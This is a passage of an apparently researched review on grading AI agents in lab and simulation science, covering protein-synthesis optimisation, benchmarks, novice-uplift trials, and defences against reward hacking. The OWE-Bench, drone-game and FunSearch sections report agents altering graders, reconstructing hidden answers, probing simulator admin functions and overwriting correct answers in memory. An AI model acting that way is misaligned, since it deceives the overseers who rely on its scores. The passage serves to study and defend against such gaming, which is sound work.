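A side experiment shows why the endpoint was a ratio. A robot ran the standard recipe and one of GPT-5's early improvements, and grew about a tenth as many colonies as a person did. But the improvement was 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for the person. Because each ran the standard recipe as a control, the robot's lower yield largely cancelled out.

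### Making protein more cheaply

OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks was far larger. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 recipes in six months. The measure of success was the cost of the ingredients per gram of a fluorescent protein.

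Each plate had 384 small wells, which held four replicates of each of 78 recipes, along with controls and known amounts of the purified protein. The software used these known amounts to convert brightness into grams per litre. GPT-5 detected early on that replicates of the same recipe differed too much, typically by more than 40%. The Ginkgo staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

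Some bad readings were not caused by the chemistry. On one plate, a unit-conversion bug in GPT-5's code left every well with only two kinds of sugar and none of the other variable ingredients, so no protein formed. An agent that treated those zeros as valid tests of its recipes would draw the wrong conclusion about them. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of automated laboratories, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single score cannot distinguish a badly chosen experiment from a badly executed one.

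The best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published one at $698. Smith and colleagues retested their leading recipes in larger tubes, and even the sixth-best was 33% cheaper than the published recipe, so the saving was not a chance result from a single well.

GPT-5's share of the saving is less clear. Smith and colleagues took the $698 per gram from the earlier publication and did not run that recipe alongside their own. Their best recipe cost about $1,283 per litre, against $1,676 for the published one, and made 27% more protein. If the published recipe had made as much protein as theirs in Ginkgo's laboratory, it would have cost about $551 per gram, and the saving would have been only 23%. Differences in the cell extract could well matter, since the Ginkgo staff improved theirs midway through the project.

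People also fixed the amounts of the two most expensive ingredients, cell extract and DNA. The standard set-up used less of both than the published recipe, and these two ingredients account for roughly five sixths of the saving per litre. GPT-5 did not choose these reductions, though it still had to find a mixture that worked well with the smaller amounts, which may have been difficult.

Performance rose most in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the published recipe. At the same time, the laboratory introduced its better extract and a new DNA template. Like the cloning study, this one included no comparison with a human team or an ordinary optimiser on the same budget.

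The project included a small test of artifact grading. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the proposed experiments before the robots ran them. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that used no scoring. Smith and colleagues say they could not tell whether the scores helped. That seems right, since so much else changed between rounds.

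OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, their more sensitive test detected nine of them.

### Predicting results that nobody has published

New experiments are slow and expensive, so a grader may use existing measurements that the entrants have not seen. An established example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or will soon work out, but have not published. Entrants receive only each protein's sequence of amino acids (its building blocks) and predict its shape. Assessors then compare the predictions with the shapes found by experiment.

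CASP's main score lays the predicted shape over the measured one and counts how many amino acids are close to their measured positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% at the four distances scores 87.5. Because the score uses several distances, one badly placed loop does not ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction.

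In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, close to the level at which the remaining differences could be due to the experiments rather than the predictions. Biologists quickly accepted the result, partly because CASP had used the same blind procedure for 26 years and AlphaFold's developers could not have tuned it to the answers.

Even here, researchers had to infer the structure from their measurements. A German laboratory had X-ray data for one of the 2020 proteins but had failed for about a decade to work out its structure, and succeeded only when it used AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point. The data still provided an independent check on the prediction, because a badly wrong starting structure would not have led to a good fit.

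Hidden measurements can also show how much a method's score on public data overstates its performance on new data. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* describes a contest in which 113 teams predicted five properties that affect whether an antibody can become a drug. The teams could train on data from 246 antibodies, and the organisers graded their predictions against withheld measurements of 80 others. Scores were consistently higher on the public data than on the hidden antibodies.

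### A simulated laboratory built from real records

A prediction contest does not test whether an agent can choose a good experiment, because the measurements already exist. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) try to address this by building an interactive copy, or twin, of a real laboratory from its records. Their 52 tasks come from sources such as laboratory notebooks, raw instrument files and published papers.

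Each task starts at a point in a laboratory's work and gives the agent everything the scientists knew at that time, but not what they found later. The agent requests experiments in ordinary language, within a budget, and then submits a report. In one task, a protein reading seems to come from cells but actually comes from soap in the liquid around them.

A second AI agent acts as the laboratory. It has the full records and a set of calculators, programs that Wan and Zhu wrote from the real laboratory's data. Suppose the scientists took readings at 30 and 40 degrees. If the tested agent asks for 40 degrees, the laboratory agent returns the recorded value. If it asks for 35, a calculator might interpolate between the two and add as much random variation as the real laboratory's repeated measurements showed. If neither the records nor the scientific literature can support an answer, the laboratory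 agent tells the tested agent that the request is beyond the simulation and doesn't charge for it.

The calculators make the twin much more faithful than a language model alone. When Wan and Zhu replayed requests from the real laboratories, a model given only the task description departed from the record 41% of the time, compared with 14% for a model with the raw files and 2% for the full laboratory agent. In a harder test on three tasks, they hid some recorded conditions and rebuilt the calculators without them. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between known points and 2.47% for conditions outside their range.

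These figures support relying on the twin only near conditions that the laboratory had tried. About 78% of the decisive experiments in the expert solutions are in the records, so the rest depend at least partly on the calculators. An agent that proposes an experiment the scientists never thought of may get no reading, even if the experiment would have worked.

An AI judge uses a rubric to compare the final report with the later findings. The grading is therefore mixed, since the evidence comes mostly from instruments but the final step is artifact grading against a reference answer. A report must state the right conclusion and support it with evidence from the agent's own experiments, and it scores zero if it gets less than full marks on any core item.

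Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. The other models and settings scored between 5.4 and 31.7. Opus 5.5 passed no task when it had no budget for experiments, so memory and the initial files were not enough to pass. Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden facts in some tasks without changing the initial files, much as Zhang and Li altered their gene data. The agents' conclusions followed the new facts in eight of the ten cases that could be judged.

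On the tasks that needed experiments, 12 of Opus 5.5's 16 failures came from a poor experimental decision, most often accepting an explanation without testing it against an alternative. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters read about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never checked the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only 70% of the sample.

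### Grading the protocol on paper

Asking for a written plan is a much cheaper way to test laboratory skill. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks, collected by comparing published laboratory protocols with versions that working scientists had changed. The model receives a question and the original protocol, and writes an answer. GPT-5.6 Terra grades the answer against a rubric based on the scientist's changes. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

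The questions are realistic, and at least two scientists with PhDs reviewed each one. But nobody carries out the model's protocol, and Sivakumar and colleagues say that their test does not measure results in the laboratory. The rubric rewards the change that one scientist made, though other changes may be as good or better. GPT-5's most effective cloning change involved spinning down the bacteria. It would probably have scored poorly under such a rubric, because biologists consider those bacteria fragile and usually avoid spinning them down, and only the colony count showed that they could withstand it.

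Wan and Zhu had Opus 5.5 write a plan before each run and checked the plan for the decisions that mattered. The model earned 87% of the available marks on decisions that the plan stated in full and 62% on decisions that the plan never mentioned. This suggests that a good plan is a sign of good performance, but a grader who read only the plan would have missed much of what the model worked out during the experiments.

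### Novices with and without AI help

The gap between written tests and laboratory work also matters for safety, because governments and AI companies want to know whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology. Written tests had suggested that it could. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

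The research organisation Active Site tested the same concern in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. They had eight weeks to complete a series of basic molecular biology tasks. The researchers registered their endpoint in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

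The trial's main endpoint was completing the whole core sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of participants did so with AI and 6.6% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a substantial effect in either direction. A rough 95% confidence interval from those counts runs from a reduction in the completion rate of more than three quarters to almost a tripling. The trial is evidence against an effect as large as the one in the written tests. If AI had multiplied the completion rate by 4.16, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four.

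There were also signs of a smaller benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 parts of the work, though this trend was not statistically significant. The same people attempted all 17 parts, so a slightly more able group could have come out ahead on most of them. If the parts were independent, such an uneven result would be very unlikely by chance.

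The written studies used different participants, tasks and measures, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of hands-on work. It still shows that a high score on troubleshooting questions is a poor predictor of what a beginner will accomplish in a laboratory. The trial is also more than a year old, so its results are weak evidence of how much help the far stronger models of late 2026 would give.

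### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

In all these studies, someone had to decide what the readings meant. This is easy for a colony count, but for a new material it can be the hardest part. The best-known example is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, where software chose the recipes and robots mixed and heated the powders. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

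The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to find out what it had made. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning software proposed which compounds might be present, and another program adjusted a calculated pattern until it resembled the measured one. The lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target compound appeared to make up most of the sample.

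*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The paper found that some of the automated fits were poor and that the software had sometimes identified the wrong compound.

Their most important objection concerned disorder. The A-Lab's targets came from computer predictions in which each element has its own fixed places in the crystal. In a real sample, two similar elements often share the same places at random, and the result may be a material that chemists already know. The ordered and disordered versions can have nearly the same diffraction pattern, apart from weak extra peaks that reveal the ordering. If the software considers only the ordered version, it can fit the pattern reasonably well and report a new compound. Leeman and colleagues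 thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

The A-Lab's team accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns better, but defended its claim that the system had made most of its targets. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Making a powder with the right overall composition is useful, even if the powder is not new. But the headline claim was about new materials, and the objection over disorder is a serious one against that claim.

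A better X-ray machine or more replicates would not have prevented this, because the same software would have misread every repeat in the same way. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting separate counts of experiments attempted, experiments with valid data and independently confirmed claims. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes and counted 41 targets as made, but its team did not report how many new materials an independent test had confirmed. Outside chemists could challenge the claims because the team had published the diffraction patterns along with the software's results.

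## How models and optimisers exploit physical graders

The A-Lab's software misidentified compounds by accident, and optimisation makes such errors more dangerous. An optimiser is any program that repeatedly changes a design to raise its score, so it keeps designs that the grader overrates along with the good ones. If one design in 10,000 triggers a bug, an engineer who tries 20 designs will almost certainly never see the bug, but a search through 50,000 will almost certainly find it and may well return a design that triggers it as the best.

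Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the intended task. A physical grader can give misleading scores in four ways, and they need different defences:

- The simulator calculates the physics wrongly for some designs.
- The physics is right, but the specification leaves out a requirement, and the winning design breaks it.
- The task has an easy answer, such as one design that nearly always passes.
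- The agent alters the grader or finds its hidden answers.

A model that gives an easy answer hasn't cheated, but its score is still misleading.

### Solar panels in mid-air

Google researchers ran into the first two problems one after the other. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for rooftop solar panel arrangements that collect more energy than a flat panel. At seven on a midsummer morning in Boston, a flat panel catches only about a third of the available direct sunlight because the sun is low. Upright panels catch more, but they shade one another.

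A language model wrote programs that generate layouts of triangular solar panels. A simulator calculated how much energy each layout would collect on 21 June, and a search then built on the most successful programs. To find shadows, the simulator divides each panel into small patches. Every six simulated minutes, it traces a line from the centre of each patch towards the sun and counts the patch as shaded if the line hits another panel.

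The first search found layouts that seemed to collect about four times as much energy as a flat panel. They did so with unsupported panels at the top of the allowed space, which let sunlight pass underneath. Brenner and colleagues say these designs violate the laws of physics, but the optics may have been correct, since a panel held there by a crane would collect the same light. The problem was that the search didn't require panels to be supported, and a simulator of light doesn't calculate whether a structure will fall down.

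To fix this, a program treats the panels as a network. It starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves to every triangle that shares a corner with one of them, and continues until it can reach no more. Any triangles it hasn't reached are floating, and the layout gets a heavy penalty. The check doesn't test strength, so a large panel that hung from its neighbour by one corner would pass, although it might not survive a strong wind.

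With this patch, the search again found layouts with very high scores, which contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. This time the simulator was wrong, because its limited numerical precision made it miss solid panels when the gaps between them were tiny. Light could then pass through one panel and be counted again on the next. Brenner and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping panels. They also had to enforce the boundary of the allowed space, because the search had placed some panels outside it to avoid the shadows.

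After each search, a coding agent and a human expert examined the winning layouts, the agent wrote a patch, and the search started again. The best resulting design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, but only 2.9% more than an open cube with the same panel area that people had designed by 2012. One more unnoticed flaw could account for a difference that small, and Brenner and colleagues don't report testing the final designs in a second simulator or building one.

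The simulator came from the 2012 study, where these weaknesses apparently did no harm because people don't design floating panels or invisible slivers. A good record with human designs is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is safe to optimise against.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It describes similar problems in MuJoCo, the physics engine that Chan and colleagues used for their mechanics scenes. In a 2020 experiment, AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the engine let agents propel themselves even when they weren't on the ground.

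The risk is probably higher when the simulator is a neural network that has learned to imitate a system from examples. Such a simulator is least reliable in situations unlike its training examples, and optimisation tends to lead to those situations. In one account, researchers trained an agent inside a network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from ever firing, but this worked only in the imitation.

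### The leaked beam and the copied limits

Even when the simulator is accurate and the specification is complete, a score can be worthless because the task is too easy to pass. Ding and Do (2026), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, give the most thorough account of this problem in *NeutronGym*. They built an environment in which AI agents design neutron instruments, which fire neutrons at a sample and record where they go to reveal the sample's structure. The agents use 22 tools to choose, place and test components, and McStas, a widely used simulator, traces the neutrons through the resulting instrument.

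The grader has four levels:

1. The design sets every required value within its allowed range and passes some geometric checks.
2. A short simulation runs to the end.
3. A full simulation records at least 500 neutrons at the detector. If the task is to maximise intensity, the design must also meet limits on the beam's shape and obey a conservation law.
4. The design meets its performance target.

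Each of the first three levels is worth a quarter of a point, and performance can add as much as half a point. The agent can't choose the random seed or the number of neutrons in the graded simulation.

Ding and Do found nine failures in their own grader and tasks. Two of these caused correct work to be rejected, although the paper introduces all nine as ways to score without designing anything. In one of the two, the grader sometimes treated an extra monitor as the main detector, so correct instruments from two models failed three times out of six.

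The most extreme failure involved small-angle scattering, in which two pinholes narrow a neutron beam before it reaches the sample. Most neutrons go straight through the sample, and a block called a beamstop absorbs them so that the detector records only the scattered ones. The task was to choose the pinhole sizes that gave the most scattered neutrons. Making both pinholes as large as possible, with no AI involved, passed 8 of 25 test cases and in one of them scored 11,992 times the target. The beam had become wider than the beamstop, so unscattered neutrons passed around the beamstop, reached the detector and were counted as signal.

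The simulated neutrons behaved just as real ones would, so this was a gap in the specification. The gap also corrupted the targets, each of which Ding and Do set by searching for the best achievable design. Of the 35 designs they stored from these searches, 22 were leaks. A legitimate design would presumably have had little chance of reaching a target based on a leak.

An upper limit on the width of the detector pattern doesn't catch the leak, because the leaked beam floods the centre of the detector and makes the pattern narrower. Ding and Do therefore set both a lower and an upper limit, and later added a geometric check that the direct beam fits within the beamstop.

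A less dramatic failure was harder to detect. The agent had to design a guide, a mirrored channel that carries neutrons to a sample, that would deliver as many neutrons as possible. The prompt limited the width of the guide's exit and the spread of angles in the beam. The best designs are right at both limits, so a rule that copied the two limits from the prompt passed 96.3% of 300 test cases. A small language model trained on this task passed 98.7%, but Ding and Do found no significant difference between the model and the rule.

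### Testing the task before testing the model

Ding and Do now put every new family of tasks through an admission test before they interpret any model's score on it. A family has one layout and many test cases with different numbers. The test uses no-model baselines, which are fixed answers or simple rules with no AI in them, and it works as follows:

1. A program tries fixed designs on all the test cases. These include a grid of possible designs, the starting design and, for some families, the solution to each case applied to all the others. It then makes small changes to the best one to see whether a nearby design does better.
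2. It tries rules that calculate a design from numbers in the prompt.
3. It takes the pass rate of the best fixed design and calculates an upper bound on the true rate, with 95% confidence.
4. It rejects the family if the starting design passes any case, if a copying rule succeeds, or if the upper bound is above 20%.

Using the upper bound keeps a family from being accepted just because too few cases were tested. If a fixed design passes 2 of 25 cases, its observed rate is only 8%, but the upper bound on its true rate is 23%, so the family is rejected. If it passes 19 of 150, its observed rate is higher, at 12.7%, but the upper bound is 18.0%, so the family is accepted.

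The program also has to try enough designs. In the pinhole task, the best fixed design on a coarse grid passed 12% of cases, but the true best was between two grid points and passed 51%.

A rule that uses real physics doesn't disqualify a family, because the task is supposed to test that physics. Ding and Do report such a rule's score next to the model's.

| Task family | Best fixed design | Best rule | Decision |
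|---|---|---|---|
| Guide, maximise neutrons | 13.3% | 96.3% | rejected |
| Pinholes, maximise scattering | 14.0% | 56.0% | kept for evaluation only |
| Curved guide, first version | 10.7% | none listed | rejected later |
| Guide, match a hidden design | 4.0% | 27.7% (physics) | admitted |
| Pinholes, match a hidden design | 12.7% | 3.3% (physics) | admitted |
| Timed choppers, match a hidden design | 2.7% | 0.0% | admitted |
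| Curved guide, revised | 8.0% | 12.7% (physics) | admitted |

The agent has to match a hidden design in all the admitted families. In the guide task, for example, the simulator calculates the spot size and spread of angles that a hidden guide produces, and the agent has to reproduce both within 5%. Copying these targets doesn't help, because the agent still has to work out which guide would produce them.

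The chosen ceiling of 20% is fairly generous. If a fixed design passes 18% of the cases in a family, a model that passes 25% has shown very little. The baseline's score on a family is therefore more informative than the family's admission.

The admission test also checks only whether a single design passes too often, so it can miss a class of designs that together do, as it did with the first curved-guide family. A curved guide filters a beam by losing short-wavelength neutrons at the bend, and the agent had to match the mix of wavelengths that came out of a hidden guide. In about a quarter of the cases, the hidden guide had filtered nothing, so almost any guide that let the whole beam through would pass. Many different designs could do this, but no single one passed more than 10.7% of all the cases.

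Ding and Do found the problem by listing the designs behind a model's 141 passes. Only 42 were different, and the model had used one of them 17 times. Ding and Do now require the hidden guide to remove between 25% and 85% of the wavelength band. But counting repeats can't replace human judgment about why the designs repeat. The revised family has slightly more repetition than the rejected one, with 63 different designs in 227 passes, but similar answers are expected there because its two targets both depend on a single cutoff wavelength.

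### Rebuilding published instruments

Ding and Do also made a small benchmark, McStasBench, from 12 published instruments. In 15 of its 16 scored tasks, the agent has to rebuild an instrument from a detailed specification, and in the other it has to improve a design.

McStas comes with example files for these instruments, so an agent may be able to look up the answer. In a pilot, agents retrieved the reference file in four of seven runs, using tools they were allowed to use. Ding and Do then disabled those tools, checked every transcript, and found no retrieval in the final runs. To test for memorisation, they asked each model to write the files without any tools. Claude Sonnet 5 could reproduce one of the 16, but it failed that task in the benchmark. Three of the tasks also change a dimension of the published instrument, so a memorised file would fail them.

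Claude Sonnet 5 had the best result, passing 7 of 16 tasks when it wrote the whole file in one attempt and 5 when it used the tools. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for 7 of 16 is 23% to 67%, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the seven models tested. They didn't include the strongest models available. On the improvement task, no model reached the target of 80% of the gain that an ordinary optimiser had found.

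These results reveal little about physical reasoning. The specifications list the components and their settings, and 32 of the 39 passes matched the reference instrument exactly on every graded quantity, as a faithful transcription would. Of the 185 failures, 162 came from runs that never produced an instrument file that compiled, and only seven came from instruments that ran properly but gave the wrong physical results.

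### Reaching the grader or its answers

The file lookups in the pilot broke no rule, but some agents deliberately try to exploit the grader. The largest audit of this behaviour is in *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, about half of them in physical engineering or scientific computing. Each of fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials. AI reviewers read every trial, and people checked every exploit attempt that was counted. An attempt counted only if the agent's commands, not just its reasoning, showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work.

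They found attempts in 38 trials (1.3%), or 1.7% if 11 borderline cases are included. Some agents tried to alter the grading machinery and others tried to reconstruct hidden test data, but none of these attempts raised a score.

Exploiting the task itself worked slightly better. One task asks for a program that turns engineering drawings into three-dimensional parts. In ten trials, the agent submitted a program that returned stored copies of the example parts, or pieces of them, and six of these programs earned some credit. In two other trials, agents broke the rules of a task about graphics-processor code. Cole and colleagues set the scores for those two trials and the six that earned credit to zero. Each model's average fell by at most 0.13 points, and the rankings did not change.

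Weak models weren't the only ones that tried to exploit the grader. Gemini 4 Argon ranked in the middle but had the highest rate of attempts, 5.3%, although seven of its 11 attempts were on one task. The true rates could be higher, since reviewers may have missed some attempts.

The success rate is low partly because the developers tried to break each grader before accepting its task. They told agents to maximise the score without doing the work, and sometimes gave them access to the grader's source code. The audit therefore measures how agents fare against graders that had already been through this testing.

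An unprepared grader did much worse. In Chen and colleagues' drone game, the interface accidentally revealed the name of the scenario, which could give away the hidden cause of the losses. The leak affected thirteen models, which repeated the hidden name in between 20% and 62% of their final reports, depending on the model. In those trials, drone survival averaged 18.5 percentage points higher than after the fix.

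For GLM-5.1, the leak raised survival from 66% to 94%. The best possible designs should reach only 78% to 85%, so something besides a better design may have contributed. Some agents had gone further than reading the name. One model often searched the simulator's administrative functions for the true settings, and in some sessions an agent tried to restart the game after a poor final result.

Chen and colleagues discovered the leak because some of the agents' reports included details about the scenario that the agents should not have known. The survival rate alone would have suggested good experimental work. A written explanation can therefore help expose a false outcome, even if it is a poor basis for the score.

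### Exploits in the real world

An optimiser can exploit a real experiment too, by taking advantage of what the instruments don't measure. In the classic example, which Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Their evolutionary program rewired transistors on a real circuit board, measured the output and kept the best versions. To force an unusual solution, Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing.

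One circuit built by an optimisation program scored almost perfectly for producing a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, but an oscilloscope showed that the frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The program had built a radio receiver, with metal tracks on the board acting as an aerial and the circuit amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

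The instrument worked correctly, but the test was too short to distinguish an oscillator from a receiver, and it took place in a room full of radio signals. A longer measurement, or moving the board somewhere with less radio interference, would probably have revealed the difference.

In a more recent case, researchers trained a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists who ran it asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and successfully retrained it. The plasma had been stable in the first run, so measuring it more accurately would not have revealed the problem, which was that the controller had not been required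 to protect the machine.

Human graders can also be fooled. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a robotic claw and chose those in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Dharna and colleagues chose their examples because they were surprising, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often it does.

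### Which defence stops which failure

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated rebuild | changes to the grader | answers that leak while the agent is working |
| Conservation-law bound | simulated energy or particles that come from nowhere | floating panels and leaked beams |
| Fresh random seeds | designs that passed partly by luck | flaws that appear in every run |
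| No-model baselines | tasks with an easy answer | easy answers that nobody tried |
| Expert inspection of winning designs | missing requirements | faults that the expert can't see |

**Isolated rebuilds.** Cole and colleagues grade submissions in isolation, much as Momeni and colleagues do with their chips. The OWE-Bench verifier takes only the files that the agent was supposed to submit and runs them with a clean copy of the checking code. Even after a clean rebuild, the correct answer needs protection during grading, because a submitted program that runs alongside it may be able to change it. Dharna and colleagues report that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, once found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

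**Conservation laws.** Mirrors and pinholes can't concentrate neutrons beyond a certain limit, so Ding and Do can calculate the highest possible intensity at a detector without knowing the best design:

I ≤ Φ × A × Ω × Δλ

Here Φ is the brightness of the source, A is the detector's area, Ω is the range of directions it accepts, and Δλ is the range of wavelengths. For the pinhole task, A and Ω describe the pinholes instead, because the detector can't receive more neutrons than they let through. The grader rejects a result more than 10% above the bound. This margin seems reasonable, since the highest legitimate result in a test of 56 extreme designs was 1.6% above the bound. But the bound is unreliable when few neutrons reach the detector. One legitimate design appeared to exceed it by 14% when only 250 neutrons were recorded, but came out 1% below it in a run with ten times as many simulated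 neutrons. The grader now applies the bound only when it has enough data.

A similar bound could have helped with the solar panels, because a structure can't absorb more direct sunlight than falls on its outline as seen from the sun. Panels credited with the same light several times could exceed that limit, but floating panels would not. The leaked neutron beam would not exceed its own limit either, because those neutrons actually came through the pinholes.

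**Fresh seeds.** In simulations that use random numbers, as with the single measurements in the cloning study, the best of many results is often partly lucky. Ding and Do once took the best of 30 noisy evaluations and found that the same design missed its target when they reran it with a new seed. They later reran 230 passing designs from a trained model with three new seeds each. About 80% passed all three times and 5% failed all three, mostly because they were close to the edge of the tolerance. Roughly a fifth of the original passes therefore depended partly on the seed. A new seed doesn't help with a deterministic simulator like the one for the solar panels, which would need new test conditions instead.

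No-model baselines take little computing time when simulations are fast. Ding and Do's simulations take about a thirtieth of a second each, so testing 1,000 fixed designs on 150 cases would need less than two hours on one processor core. The same test would be far too expensive in a laboratory, where a researcher might be able to test only a few simple rules.

**Expert inspection.** The best place to look for exploits is among the highest scores, because optimisation selects for them. Inspection has to be repeated after every fix, since one exploit can hide another. The solar-panel slivers appeared only after Brenner and colleagues had dealt with the floating panels.

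An expert can also mistake a discovery for an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe how the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, whose properties are linked. He calculated that the equipment he let it use could produce at most nine-dimensional entanglement, but the program returned a design that produced ten-dimensional entanglement. After several days of discussion, he and his supervisor established that the design was valid and used a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known about.

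## Simulator scores as training rewards

Ding and Do removed tasks with easy answers partly because they wanted to train a model on the rest. A search that exploits a flawed grader returns one bad design, but a model trained on the same grader may learn to produce that kind of design whenever it sees a similar task.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a grader gives each one a score called the reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of this work has used mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run tests. For physical problems, a simulator can supply the reward, so the model learns from how its designs perform in simulation as well as from examples people wrote.

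### From scores to training

Most of the studies below use a procedure called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the others use close relatives of it:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. The grader scores each attempt.
3. The training program compares each reward R with the rest of the group:

   A = (R − group average) / (group standard deviation)

4. It makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

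If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens often when the task is hard and the grader only passes or fails each attempt. If each attempt has a probability p of passing, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the example of a 10% success rate with groups of 16, where 18.5% of groups fail completely. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a model whose success rate had dropped to 2%, so that about 85% of its groups of eight gave no training signal.

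Groups in which every attempt passes are as useless for training as groups in which every attempt fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends either a reward with a range of values or an algorithm that discards groups in which all attempts get the same result.

### Credit for near misses

Ding and Do use a range of values. Once a design has cleared the first three levels of their grader, which are worth 0.25 each, its reward is

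R = 0.75 + 0.25 × min(r, 2)

In the matching tasks used for training, r is the tolerance divided by the worst relative error. With a tolerance of 5% and a worst error of 4%, r is 1.25 and the reward is 1.0625. The design passes because r is above 1. The reward is capped at 1.25, which it reaches when the worst error is half the tolerance.

A design that fails still gets more credit the closer it comes. Suppose four attempts all miss the 5% tolerance:

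| Worst error | r | Reward | A | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.875 | +1.61 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.813 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.800 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.775 | −1.10 | 0 |

Pass/fail grading would teach the model nothing here because all four designs fail. With partial credit, training favours the first design, although its error is twice the limit. The small spread in the four rewards, only a tenth of a point, hardly matters because dividing by their standard deviation magnifies small differences.

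### What the neutron training achieved

Ding and Do trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the guide task. The model chooses a guide's entrance width, exit width and mirror coating, and has ten turns to test and revise its design. It was trained on guides 6 to 12 metres long. On 300 held-out cases with guides of 12.5 to 16 metres, its pass rate rose from 11.3% before training to 76.7% after. A second run with a different random seed reached 69.0%. Without training, Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, also passed 11.3%.

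The simulator scored about 14,000 designs over the whole run. At its speed, this would take one processor core roughly eight minutes, out of about three and a half hours of training. Few laboratories could provide rewards nearly this fast.

Ding and Do also trained separate models on three other matching tasks, with one training run per task. Pass rates rose from 26.0% to 44.3% for pinholes, from 2.0% to 46.7% for timed choppers and from 23.0% to 75.7% for curved guides.

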